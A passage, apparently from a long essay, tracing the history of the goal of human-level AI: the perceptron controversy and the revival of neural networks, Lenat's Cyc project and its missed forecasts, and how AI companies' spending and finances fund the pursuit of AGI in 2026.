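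People who worked on neural networks, which learn from examples, usually preferred to call their work "machine learning". In 2011, the organisers of Europe's main AI conference invited machine learning specialists to help choose its papers, but few were interested.

The AI winter was only part of the reason for the new names. Buchanan recalls that AAAI's founders considered many alternatives in 1979 because the term "artificial intelligence" was already controversial, even among themselves. They kept the term partly because the initials AAAI resembled those of the AAAS, a respected scientific society.

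The goal was changing as well as the name. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, wrote that AI had begun with the aim of giving programs the general problem-solving ability of humans, and had then moved to programs that were good at one specialised task. Peter Hart's career is a good example. When ARPA stopped paying for the robot at SRI, where he worked, he turned to an expert system for finding minerals. He then ran an AI laboratory for an oil services company, and in 1983 he started his own business. Each move probably made sense for him but took him further from a general-purpose machine.

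Brooks, who later ran MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1991 that nobody talked any more about reproducing the full range of human intelligence. He saw "a retreat into specialized subproblems". Lighthill had forecast something close to this in 1973. He wrongly expected researchers to abandon the goal completely, but he was fairly accurate about how most of them would spend the 1990s.

AAAI had to find a new way to explain what AI was for. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, describes the society's main challenge from 1993 to 1995 as setting a direction that most researchers could support, with realistic promises about the coming decade. In April 1994 AAAI held a meeting to help ARPA, as DARPA was then called, plan its spending on basic AI research. Researchers and their main sponsor were setting the field's aims together, which tends to favour aims that the sponsor can check within a few years.

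Menzies wrote in 2003 that the original goal of human-level intelligence still attracted talented graduate students, who could "pay the rent" by using AI in computer games while they worked towards it. The games industry had revenues of about $17 billion in 2002. Jobs in games make it easy to stay in the field, but a student who takes one may spend a whole career on games.

### Nilsson asks for seriousness

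In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson claimed that AI was beginning to return to general, humanlike programs, which would use specialised ones as tools. Ten years later he was still arguing for human-level AI, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005).

Nilsson blamed the retreat partly on a desire to be respectable. In a passage that Santilli reproduces, he complained that colleagues who had made solid progress were afraid of looking foolish again, so they concentrated on "aids to human thought" and neglected the attempt to build a mind. This is direct testimony of goal displacement from someone who had watched it for forty years. But he was also campaigning for the original goal, so he had some reason to overstate the retreat.

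Nilsson's 2005 paper proposed replacing Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his basic requirement, that AI programs be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. The fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that Nilsson then changed the test slightly. He asked only whether people could automate a job, even if no one had done so, partly because many existing jobs were likely to disappear anyway.

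The test would have given AI a single number that outsiders could follow from year to year, like fusion's energy gain. But the number would be easy to misread, because engineers might reach 50% without any general intelligence, by automating half of all jobs with thousands of separate programs, none of which could learn a new job. Nilsson himself wanted a system that people could teach, like a new employee. The definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey is quite similar to his test and also compares machines with workers in different occupations.

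Few of his colleagues expected to see a machine pass it. In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer study. The organisers asked attendees when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. About 18% said within 50 years, 41% said more than 50 years and 41% said never.

In 1972, 59% of the computer scientists surveyed had expected human-level AI within 50 years. The change in opinion may be smaller than it looks, because the two groups differed and simulating every aspect of intelligence is a stricter standard than matching an adult's abilities. Even so, four-fifths of the people who came to celebrate the founding of AI did not expect the field to achieve its original aim by its hundredth anniversary.

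### A small group revives the goal

The term "artificial general intelligence" came from people who wanted to separate the original goal from what AI had become. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on future military technology, but it did not catch on. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book of essays about building machines with general intelligence. Shane Legg, who had worked with him, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the book came out in 2007. Goertzel and others held a workshop in 2006 and the first AGI conference in 2008.

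The group proposed its own tests. Goertzel suggested that a robot should enrol at a university, take the same classes as human students and earn a degree. Another test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar home and make coffee. Several members later drew up a plan for the subject and took their overall goal from Nilsson's 2005 paper.

Most AI researchers paid little attention to the AGI movement. Brooks reviewed its output in 2018 and was unimpressed. Its journal had published 47 papers in ten years, many of them theoretical, and its conference had about twenty papers a year. One computer vision journal had published 2,080 articles since 1987. He told journalists who expected the movement to produce a working system soon that they were "really, really confused".

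Brooks also objected to the idea that anyone had revived the goal of human-level AI. He wrote that all AI researchers had ultimately been interested in general human intelligence, and that thousands of them had been working on it for 62 years. This seems to conflict with his 1991 complaint, but both statements could be true if researchers kept the ambition while working on narrower problems. The chemists of the Paris Academy also stayed interested in gold-making after they stopped defending it in public, although some of them continued the experiments.

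He was right that the group had built very little. A count of its papers doesn't measure its main influence, which was to give people a name for the goal and a place to meet others who took it seriously. Legg went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010.

### Was AI a degenerating programme?

In November 2012 Kevin Korb, who studied AI and the philosophy of science at Monash University in Australia, described AI as "a degenerating scientific research program" in the title of a lecture. According to *A History of AI* (2013), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he began with the puzzle that thousands of people had worked on AI since Turing's 1950 paper and had achieved a great deal, "but where is the AI?"

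Korb listed three common answers. The first was Dreyfus's view that programs based on rules and symbols could never reproduce human intelligence. The second was that AI was nearly here and researchers would be able to simulate a human brain within another decade or two. The third was that AI would need the work of many scientists over many generations.

In 2012, one could reasonably have called the search for human-level AI degenerating by Lakatos's standard. The founders' forecasts had failed, and McCarthy had replaced his with one so wide that it could hardly fail. Researchers who made progress often avoided the subject, and many people at AI@50 thought the goal was impossible.

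The label fits the field as a whole much less well. In 1995 a computer steered a van for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles of a trip across the United States, while people worked the brake and accelerator. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by the end of the 1990s ordinary home computers could take dictation. Outsiders could check all of these results. But each system did only one kind of task, so its success was only weak evidence for the Dartmouth conjecture that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence.

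The timing of Korb's lecture was unlucky. That same year, a neural network easily won an important image-recognition competition, which set off a new wave of investment. Within fourteen years, people were using single systems that could translate, write software and prove mathematical theorems. If forecasts of AGI by about 2027 are right, Korb's second answer will have been roughly correct about the date, although not about simulating the brain. His third would also be partly right, since the work would have taken more than seventy years.

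Lakatos had warned that a degenerating programme can recover, and the search for human-level AI did. In hindsight, Branahl's word "stagnant" describes the search before 2012 better than "degenerating", because one of the main obstacles lay outside the programme. The methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power and data than anyone had in 1990. Researchers at the time could not have been sure of that, and almost forty years of failed forecasts would have supported anyone who blamed the Dartmouth conjecture instead.

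## Neural networks and Cyc: one approach mostly abandoned, one kept for forty years

Researchers began building neural networks, which learn from examples, in the 1950s. Most of them had given up by 1970, but a neural network won the 2012 image competition. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc on nearly the opposite principle, that people would have to write down common sense for a computer rule by rule. He was still defending it when he died in 2023. Lenat and the few remaining neural network researchers both disagreed with most of their colleagues for decades, but only the neural network researchers' approach worked.

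### What a perceptron could learn

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the best-known early neural network, the perceptron, with money from the Office of Naval Research (ONR). *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the machine as having 400 inputs arranged in a square, like a very coarse camera. The inputs fed 512 intermediate units, which fed eight output units through connections of adjustable strength, or "weights". Each output unit added up its weighted signals and fired if the total exceeded a threshold.

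Rosenblatt trained the perceptron by showing it pictures, such as a triangle, and adjusting the weights whenever the output was wrong. He proved that if any set of weights could do the task, this procedure would find one in a finite number of steps. The proof does not guarantee that suitable weights exist, and for some very simple tasks they don't.

Suppose an output unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit fires only when both inputs are on. But no weights and threshold can make it fire only when exactly one input is on, a function called "exclusive or". With both inputs off, the total is zero and the unit must not fire, so the threshold can't be negative. Each weight must exceed the threshold, because either input alone should make the unit fire. With both inputs on, the total is then higher still, so the unit fires when it shouldn't.

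An extra "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output unit. If the output unit's threshold is 0.5, it fires when one input is on, because the total is 1, but not when both are on, because the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Researchers knew by 1961 that hidden units made networks far more powerful, but they did not know how to train them, because they could not tell from a wrong answer at the output which of the earlier connections had caused it.

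### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

In 1963 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert began a mathematical study of what perceptrons could not do, which they published in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. They studied machines that took a picture as input and had one layer of adjustable weights, with each intermediate unit connected to only a small part of the picture. They proved that such a machine could not determine whether the picture contained an odd or even number of dark squares, because at least one intermediate unit would have to be connected to every square in the picture.

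They also proved that the perceptron could not determine whether a figure was all in one piece. A figure in two pieces can be drawn so that changing either its left end or its right end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves them separate, which is the "exclusive or" problem again. If each intermediate unit covers only a small patch, none can register both ends at once, and the output unit adds up the evidence from the patches. To class the figure correctly when only one end is changed, either change alone must push the total above the threshold. Both together then push it higher, and the perceptron wrongly classes the figure with both changes as connected.

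Minsky and Papert offered no such proof for networks with several adjustable layers, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that somebody might yet find a powerful learning theorem. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block answered in 1970 that perceptron researchers had never regarded the single-layer machine as their final design. He also pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a model of human perception need not be able to either.

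Many AI researchers nevertheless took the book as proof that all neural networks were a dead end. Papert acknowledged this in 1988. He also admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the work, and that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were wasting research money. His *One AI or Many?* describes how the standard history gives him a part in a "romantic story" with echoes of a fairy tale.

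### Why most researchers left

The book had less effect than that story suggests. Two of the three main American groups had left the field by about 1966, three years before Minsky and Papert published the book. Members of both groups told Olazaran that they could not find a way to train more than one layer.

In its work on neural networks, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Widrow found that a learning rule he had invented for these networks worked very well in radio antennas, where one artificial neuron was enough. Engineers at Bell Laboratories applied the same ideas to telephone lines, and the rule later became standard in modems. Frustrated with neural networks and happy with the antenna work, Widrow switched to the latter.

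The second group was at the Stanford Research Institute and included Nils Nilsson, who later campaigned for human-level AI. Its money was running out, and each improvement to its neural network took more effort than the last. The group hired one of Minsky's students to teach its members Lisp, then spent about two years persuading ARPA to pay for a robot. They still wanted to build an intelligent machine, but they took up symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols.

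Rosenblatt stayed, but he could not get enough money for the large machines he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR, told Olazaran that the office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, while ARPA was giving some projects millions. Rosenblatt was not promising ARPA any practical use. Denicoff had also heard many researchers insist that they needed only another year and "just one more million dollars". Rosenblatt's approach turned out to be good, but a funder had no easy way to distinguish him from the others. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday, while still planning a perceptron that would see, hear and speak.

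In Olazaran's interpretation, the dispute ended for social reasons. He argues that scientists can always find another way to read the evidence, so a controversy ends when one side has too many allies for the other to compete. Symbolic AI had ARPA's money, the best computers and the most prestigious laboratories. In a 1996 article, he argues that the rise of symbolic AI as an institution led to the "official" view that researchers had to abandon neural networks.

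This explains well how a guess about multilayer networks came to be treated as an established result. It explains less well why people left before 1969, since they said they had met a technical problem they could not solve and had found something better to do. The problem was real, and no solution came into wide use for another twenty years. Computers were also poorly suited to neural networks. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong post, argues that networks with many parallel connections would have needed unaffordable amounts of silicon, whereas an ordinary computer reuses one small calculating unit for everything.

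### The people who stayed

A small number of researchers continued working on neural networks through the 1970s. Olazaran's list includes Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson and Leon Cooper in the United States, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. Few of them depended on the main AI laboratories. Cooper was a physicist who had won a Nobel Prize for work on superconductivity, and Anderson was a psychologist who studied memory.

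Their fields gave them a reason to study networks even if nobody ever built an intelligent machine from them. A psychologist could publish a model of how people recall a word from part of it, and a biologist could publish one of how nerve fibres from the eye find their places in the brain. Colleagues judged the work by whether it explained something about brains or behaviour. The work needed mathematics and some computer time, which cost much less than a robot. Grossberg, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1967 to 1975, remembered "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert, but they did not control the journals he published in.

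Widrow's engineers also kept part of the approach in daily use, and millions of modems eventually contained what was in effect a single artificial neuron.

### Revival, and a second decline

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called back-propagation could train hidden units. Paul Werbos had described a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people noticed. The main change is to replace the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The program can then use calculus to find each weight's effect on the error, working back layer by layer from the output. It adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process for thousands or millions of examples.

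Rumelhart and Hinton belonged to the Parallel Distributed Processing group of psychologists and computer scientists. Olazaran credits the group with bringing neural networks back into AI by connecting the scattered research of the 1970s with the growing interest in parallel computers and symbolic AI's difficulties with tasks such as recognising patterns. Researchers who had left neural networks, including Widrow, returned to them. According to one report, Minsky told a conference in 1988 that he regretted the chilling effect of his book.

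The enthusiasm faded again in the 1990s. Networks with many layers were slow and difficult to train, and few researchers had enough labelled examples. Newer methods, especially the support vector machine, often worked as well and had a clearer mathematical theory. Many researchers moved to these methods, but Hinton at Toronto, Yoshua Bengio at Montreal and Yann LeCun, first at Bell Laboratories and later at New York University, kept working on multilayer networks.

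In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) agreed to support a programme led by Hinton that brought the three of them together with other like-minded researchers. The programme cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, far too little to run a large laboratory, but the members already had salaries and students. The money paid for them to meet regularly and exchange methods, which mattered when few other people wanted to discuss the subject.

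Eventually computers became fast enough, and datasets large enough, for neural networks to work well. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The basic training method was still back-propagation, and training took less than a week on two graphics cards made for computer games. The network could offer five labels for each new picture, and all five were wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the best rival system.

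### Lenat's plan to write down common sense

Lenat came to Cyc after two of his programs had stalled. His doctoral project, the Automated Mathematician, began with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for combining them and judging which results were interesting. It rediscovered prime numbers and then drifted into trivial arithmetic. His next program, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. It helped him win a war-game tournament in 1981, and he credited the win 60% to himself and 40% to the program. EURISKO too stopped finding anything new.

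He concluded that people avoid this because they can draw on vast everyday knowledge. A doctor, for example, can think of surrounding an infection as a general surrounds an army. In his view a machine could learn only things close to what it already knew, so somebody had to supply a large amount of knowledge first. He compared this to priming a pump. Once Cyc had enough common sense, it would start learning by reading, and after reaching the limits of human knowledge it would do its own experiments.

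Work on Cyc began in 1984. The following year, Lenat and his colleagues estimated that twenty people could encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993, using about 150 person-years of labour. They soon saw that encyclopedias leave out exactly the knowledge they needed, because encyclopedia writers assume that readers already have it. One early test was to understand the statements that Napoleon died in 1821 and that Wellington was greatly saddened. A reader has to know that death is permanent, that the two men had fought each other, and that people sometimes mourn an enemy.

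Staff wrote such knowledge in a logical language, as statements like "every human is mortal". They had to divide the statements into thousands of contexts, because people hold conflicting beliefs and something true in 1985 may be false now. Separate programs then drew conclusions from the statements. One was general enough to handle any question, but it was so slow that the company turned it off in 2010 and relied on more than a thousand specialised ones.

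Lenat repeatedly announced that Cyc was close to the point where it could learn for itself:

| Year of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993 | The team changed its plan |
| 1991 | 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, enough for Cyc to learn more easily by reading | About 1 million in 1995 |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, as many as a typical person knows | About 15 million in 2015 |
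| 2016 | Cyc is essentially complete | No sign of independent learning by 2025 |

Lenat's estimate of how many facts Cyc needed changed along with the predicted date. He put it at about ten million in the early 1990s and spoke of a hundred million in 2001, but in 2015 he said that Cyc was 95% of the way there with fifteen million.

In *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, Liu reports that forty years of work produced 30 million rules, took 2,000 person-years and cost $200 million. The labour was about thirteen times the 1985 estimate, although that estimate covered only the encyclopedia stages. Liu concludes that "there remains no evidence of its general intelligence".

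### Who paid for Cyc

Cyc survived by changing funders twice. For its first ten years it belonged to the research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The members were paying for long-term research, so Lenat did not have to sell a product or publish much.

As the consortium wound down in 1995, Lenat moved the project into a company, Cycorp, which won its first large government contract a year later. By 2002 Cyc had cost about $60 million, including $25 million from the military. Work for the intelligence agencies grew after the September 2001 attacks. For example, Cycorp built a database of more than 2,000 terrorists and 700 terrorist groups that analysts could query in simple English.

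Cyc then moved into commercial use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a new company, Lucid, was selling Cyc's capabilities to banks and had worked with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital. Doctors there could type a description of the patients they needed for a study, and the system was meant to find them and show why they matched.

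Lenat told an interviewer in 2005 that Cycorp had to "tack with the funding winds", and that perhaps half of its funding took Cyc in the direction it needed to go. The company took the rest to stay in business. At a meeting of expert-system pioneers in 2018, a speaker from Cycorp described the company as the last large expert-systems company still operating. Survival would have been a modest ambition in 1984, and the change looks much like goal displacement, except that Lenat himself never gave up the original aim.

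Cycorp had no debts, its employees owned it, and its customers paid for particular services whether or not Cyc ever became intelligent, so no outsider could end the project the way Peel had ended Babbage's. The company carried on after Lenat's death, and so did the broader idea. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write that the goal of building something like Cyc "still persists", though one of them, Michael Witbrock, had been a senior figure at Cycorp.

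### Lenat's defence and Liu's objections

Lenat thought his critics wanted a "free lunch". Programs that learned from data could give impressive demonstrations, he argued, but they matched patterns without understanding them, failed unpredictably in new situations and could not explain their answers. In his view, the work of writing down common sense remained undone because it was slow and unglamorous, so academics avoided it.

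Lenat's best practical evidence came from the Cleveland Clinic. Cycorp had to add about 120,000 assertions for the hospital, but Lenat reported that 95% of the assertions the system used to answer questions were already in Cyc. If that is right, general knowledge collected for no particular customer did save work later. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" and admires Lenat's tenacity, but admits that he never managed to use the system himself.

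Cycorp released part of Cyc to the public in the early 2000s, withdrew it in 2017 and took most of its technical documents offline. Its papers usually described new ways to add knowledge to Cyc and seldom showed the system's output. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to logic-based AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do.

Liu's most damaging objection is that if Cyc had enough knowledge by 2016, it should have begun to learn from books. The company explained that Cyc still could not understand ordinary language well enough. But the stored knowledge was supposed to make that understanding possible, so the company was in effect conceding that the plan had not worked. Liu also notes that for forty years Lenat used almost the same arguments against each new rival, whether neural network or search engine. Some former employees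 wrote on an internet forum that programmers often built answers by hand to make a demonstration work the next day. These accounts are anonymous, but they would explain why Lenat remained so confident.

Lenat softened his position near the end of his life. Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* describes his hope for a hybrid of Cyc and large language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots. Part of this idea has held up well, since mathematicians now use logical software such as Lean to check proofs that neural networks find. But his central claim, that people must first write down the rules of common sense, has not held up. Lenat liked to test understanding with pairs of sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". A reader needs common sense to see that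 "they" changes from the councilmen to the demonstrators. Language models now do this routinely, and they learned how from text.

### What an observer could have seen in 1995

In 1995 Cyc was eleven years old and the perceptron nearly forty. Both had devoted supporters and a poor record of prediction, so an observer could not have chosen between them by the length of the effort or the number of missed dates. Experts with much better information also disagreed. That March, two researchers at Bell Laboratories each bet a dinner on the future of neural networks, and both lost. Vladimir Vapnik, a creator of the support vector machine, bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use networks like those of 1995. Larry Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why large networks worked.

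Public tests were one useful sign. In the same year, researchers at Bell Laboratories compared methods on a shared collection of handwritten digits, so anyone with the data could repeat the comparison. The best combination of neural networks misread 0.7% of the digits, a support vector machine 1.1% and a simple linear method 8.4%. Cyc had demonstrations, such as finding a picture of a rock climber when a user asked for "an adventurous man", but its own staff chose the examples. By 1995, an observer could see that neural networks worked on at least one practical problem and that Cyc's abilities were hard to check. These results gave less reason to prefer neural networks to the support vector machine, which came close without built-in information about the layout of an image.

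The number of outside users would also have favoured neural networks. A graduate student could program back-propagation in a few days from a published description and apply it to a new problem, and by 1995 people in many fields had done so. Extending Cyc required access to the system and training in its language. This difference also meant that errors came to light faster in neural networks, because hundreds of independent groups were finding out where the networks failed, while most of the people who knew Cyc's weaknesses worked for Lenat.

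The most informative sign was probably the effect of faster computers, though it was also the easiest to miss. Gerald Tesauro at IBM had trained a neural network to play backgammon against itself. After 300,000 practice games, it lost to human experts by 13 points over 51 games. A later version, which had played 1.5 million practice games and looked further ahead when choosing moves, lost to a former world champion by a single point over 40 games. The extra practice and the deeper search both needed more computing, which was getting cheaper every year. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same budget would buy about 360 times as much in 2012 as in 1995.

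Faster computers did not help Cyc's staff think of rules faster. By 1995 they had entered about a million assertions with roughly 100 person-years of work. If the threshold was ten million, the other nine million would take 900 person-years at that rate. A staff of fifty would need eighteen years and finish in 2013, which is much closer to what happened than any of Lenat's forecasts. He expected Cyc to speed up the work by helping to teach itself, but Liu estimates that the cost of each assertion stayed about the same from 1990 to 2010. An observer could have learned a great deal by checking that figure every few years.

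None of this would have justified much confidence in neural networks as a route to AGI. Early attempts to repeat the backgammon result in chess and Go were disappointing, and nobody in 1995 had trained a network on nearly as much text as language models later required. A careful observer could have predicted the 2012 breakthrough only by luck, but could have judged that neural networks deserved more support than they were about to get and that Cyc should pass an independent test before receiving another large grant.

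A funder who judged neural networks by the same signs twenty years earlier, in 1975, would have wrongly rejected them. Researchers had no widely known method for training hidden units, no shared tests and few uses beyond Widrow's antennas and modems. Those who stayed were right to do so mainly because their work cost little. A psychologist who spends some paid time on an unpopular model can be wrong for thirty years at little expense, and only a few such people have to be right for an approach to survive. Cyc cost an average of about $5 million a year for forty years. Spending on that scale needs stronger evidence than a small academic project does, and after the first ten years Lenat had little evidence that an outsider could check.

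## AI companies since 2010: what pays for the pursuit now

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained their 2012 network on two graphics cards, which almost any university could afford. A few months later Google bought the small company they had formed and hired all three. Within ten years the leading AI systems needed far more computing power than a university could pay for, and most of the direct pursuit of AGI had moved to a handful of companies.

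### How companies took over the goal

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, when most academics avoided the term. They had almost nothing to sell and relied on a few rich investors until Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, partly because its founders did not want Google to control AGI. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm to raise more money for computing, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars. Several employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it soon had millions of paying customers.

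In its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) notes that more and more researchers work for companies because the hardware is easier to get there. Professors with secure salaries kept AI research going through earlier funding slumps, but company researchers keep their jobs only while customers or investors keep paying.

AI researchers now earn much more while they pursue AGI. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still a non-profit. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. AI companies also pay people partly in shares, so researchers' pay would fall if investors became less hopeful, even if nobody lost a job.

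### What the companies spend and earn

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Some of that goes on things like Amazon's warehouses, but AI data centres account for most of the growth. Fusion companies have raised $14.24 billion in private money in total, which would cover about a week of the four companies' planned spending.

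The analyst firm TrendForce uses a wider count of nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese companies. It expects their capital spending to reach $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). According to Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings is 2.5% of national output, about twice the average for 2009–2024.

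The companies that aim most openly at AGI earn far less than this. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, which is recent income scaled up to a full year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that this was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. At that rate, it would lose $54 billion in a year, slightly more than its annualised revenue.

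Anthropic's finances look better, despite its large reported losses. It lost $42 billion in 2025, while its revenue grew twelvefold, but *"We must pay Google the difference"* (Dina, 2026) explains that $34 billion of the loss was an accounting charge. The prospectus it published in October 2026 showed a further net loss of $80.7 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this to a rise in the company's value, which forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more in cash than it spent. It still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and in November it raised another $81 billion by selling shares to the public, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

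That valuation depends on a lot of future growth. If investors would pay twenty times annual profit for a mature company, Anthropic would need to earn $75 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion. It has also promised to buy computing. Dina puts these commitments at $518 billion, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel, and Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Even with the money from the share sale, Anthropic had well under half of the lower figure in hand, so customers or new investors will have to pay for the rest.

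### What a prize in a hundred years is worth today

Investors discount future money because they could invest elsewhere in the meantime. Suppose AGI would be worth $10 trillion to whoever built it, and would certainly arrive in exactly 100 years. A dollar invested at 5% a year would grow to about $131.50 (1.05¹⁰⁰) by then, so the $10 trillion is worth $10 trillion divided by 131.5, or about $76 billion, today. At 7%, a dollar would grow to about $868, and the $10 trillion is worth only about $12 billion today.

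| Years until the prize | Value today at 5% | Value today at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $7.8 trillion | $7.1 trillion |
| 10 | $6.1 trillion | $5.1 trillion |
| 25 | $3.0 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 50 | $872 billion | $339 billion |
| 100 | $76 billion | $12 billion |

The four large companies spend about $2 billion a day, so $76 billion would pay for 38 days and $12 billion for six. Yet either sum would have to pay for a century of research. No shareholder would accept that, so products sold now and hopes of early success must justify the current spending.

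A more realistic investor buys a small chance of success each year. In Davidson's model, someone who started with his central estimate would put the yearly chance of AGI at 1 in 400 after a century of failure. Another year of research would then be worth up to $25 billion ($10 trillion divided by 400) to a sponsor who could keep the whole prize. At the start, when the chance was 1 in 300, a year of research would have been worth about $33 billion. So even after a century of failure, there would be a case for spending many times what the world spends on fusion. But to justify $730 billion a year by the prize alone, investors would need to believe the yearly chance was more than 7%.

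These figures are favourable to AGI because they leave out the possibility that rivals would share the prize or governments would tax it heavily. But $10 trillion may be too low a value for a machine that could do most human work.

A government or a charity could reasonably be more patient and use a discount rate of 2%, which would make the prize in 100 years worth about $1.4 trillion today. But governments have often been impatient in practice. American fusion budgets, for example, rose and fell with the price of oil.

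### Motives other than profit

Competition can keep a company spending even if its managers would prefer to slow down, because each company's spending gives the others a reason to spend more. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. The company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. AAAI describes countries as competing just as fiercely, and rivalry with Japan also raised AI budgets in the 1980s.

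Many researchers also expect AI to do a lot of good. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 people who had published AI papers. Of these, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier survey. Only 7.6% of those invited took part, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented. Respondents most often chose better access to education and easier work as benefits, according to Tech Brew (2025). Neither requires AGI, so researchers who want them could spend a whole career in AI without caring whether anyone ever builds AGI.

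Tech Brew also reports that 51% of the researchers agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed. The question gave no date. People who believe this can argue that refusing to build AGI would only change who builds it, and that somebody careful should. Anthropic's founders reasoned along these lines. In 2023 Hinton told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done his work if he had not. The argument conveniently lets the people who make it do well-paid, interesting work with a clearer conscience, but it is still a fair point when several rivals are close to succeeding.

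Rivalry and the belief that someone else will build AGI would weaken after a long failure, when nobody seemed close to succeeding. Curiosity and the hope of being first would survive better because people can act on them with little money. A few number theorists kept trying to be the first to settle the Riemann hypothesis even when it looked hopeless. But curiosity is not enough to get data centres funded.

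### What researchers put first

AAAI's 2025 report included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them in universities and a fifth in companies. About 20% of respondents were students. When asked to choose, 77% prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% prioritised pursuing AGI directly. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the survey's finding that 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

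The 77% doesn't necessarily mean that the field has lost interest in AGI, because the question set acceptable risks against the pursuit of AGI, and a researcher could want both. Other answers suggest that researchers still had the old ambition. Just over half of the participants answered the questions about reasoning, and 89% of these thought it valuable or essential for AI research to focus on human-level reasoning.

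The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% of the survey's respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, and 82% wanted the public to control any AGI that private companies developed. Someone could oppose a pause to protect other AI research, so the answers do not show that 70% were eager to reach AGI.

Most of these people expected existing methods to fail and still wanted the research to go on. This gives some support to the idea that the pursuit could survive a long disappointment, but that opinion was easy to hold in early 2025, when money was plentiful. The survey did not test how many would stay if their funding disappeared. Its participants were also mostly academics, and staff at the companies that do most of the direct work on AGI could be very different.

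### Should the field drop AGI as its goal?

Some researchers want the field to give up AGI as an organising goal without waiting for failure. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that it makes six existing problems worse:

- People talk about AGI as though they agreed on what it means, and they do not.
- A vague goal leads to vague experiments, whose results researchers can interpret as progress whatever happens.
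- Definitions of AGI include judgements about which abilities matter, but researchers present them as purely technical.
- Money, fashion or luck can decide which goals the field adopts.
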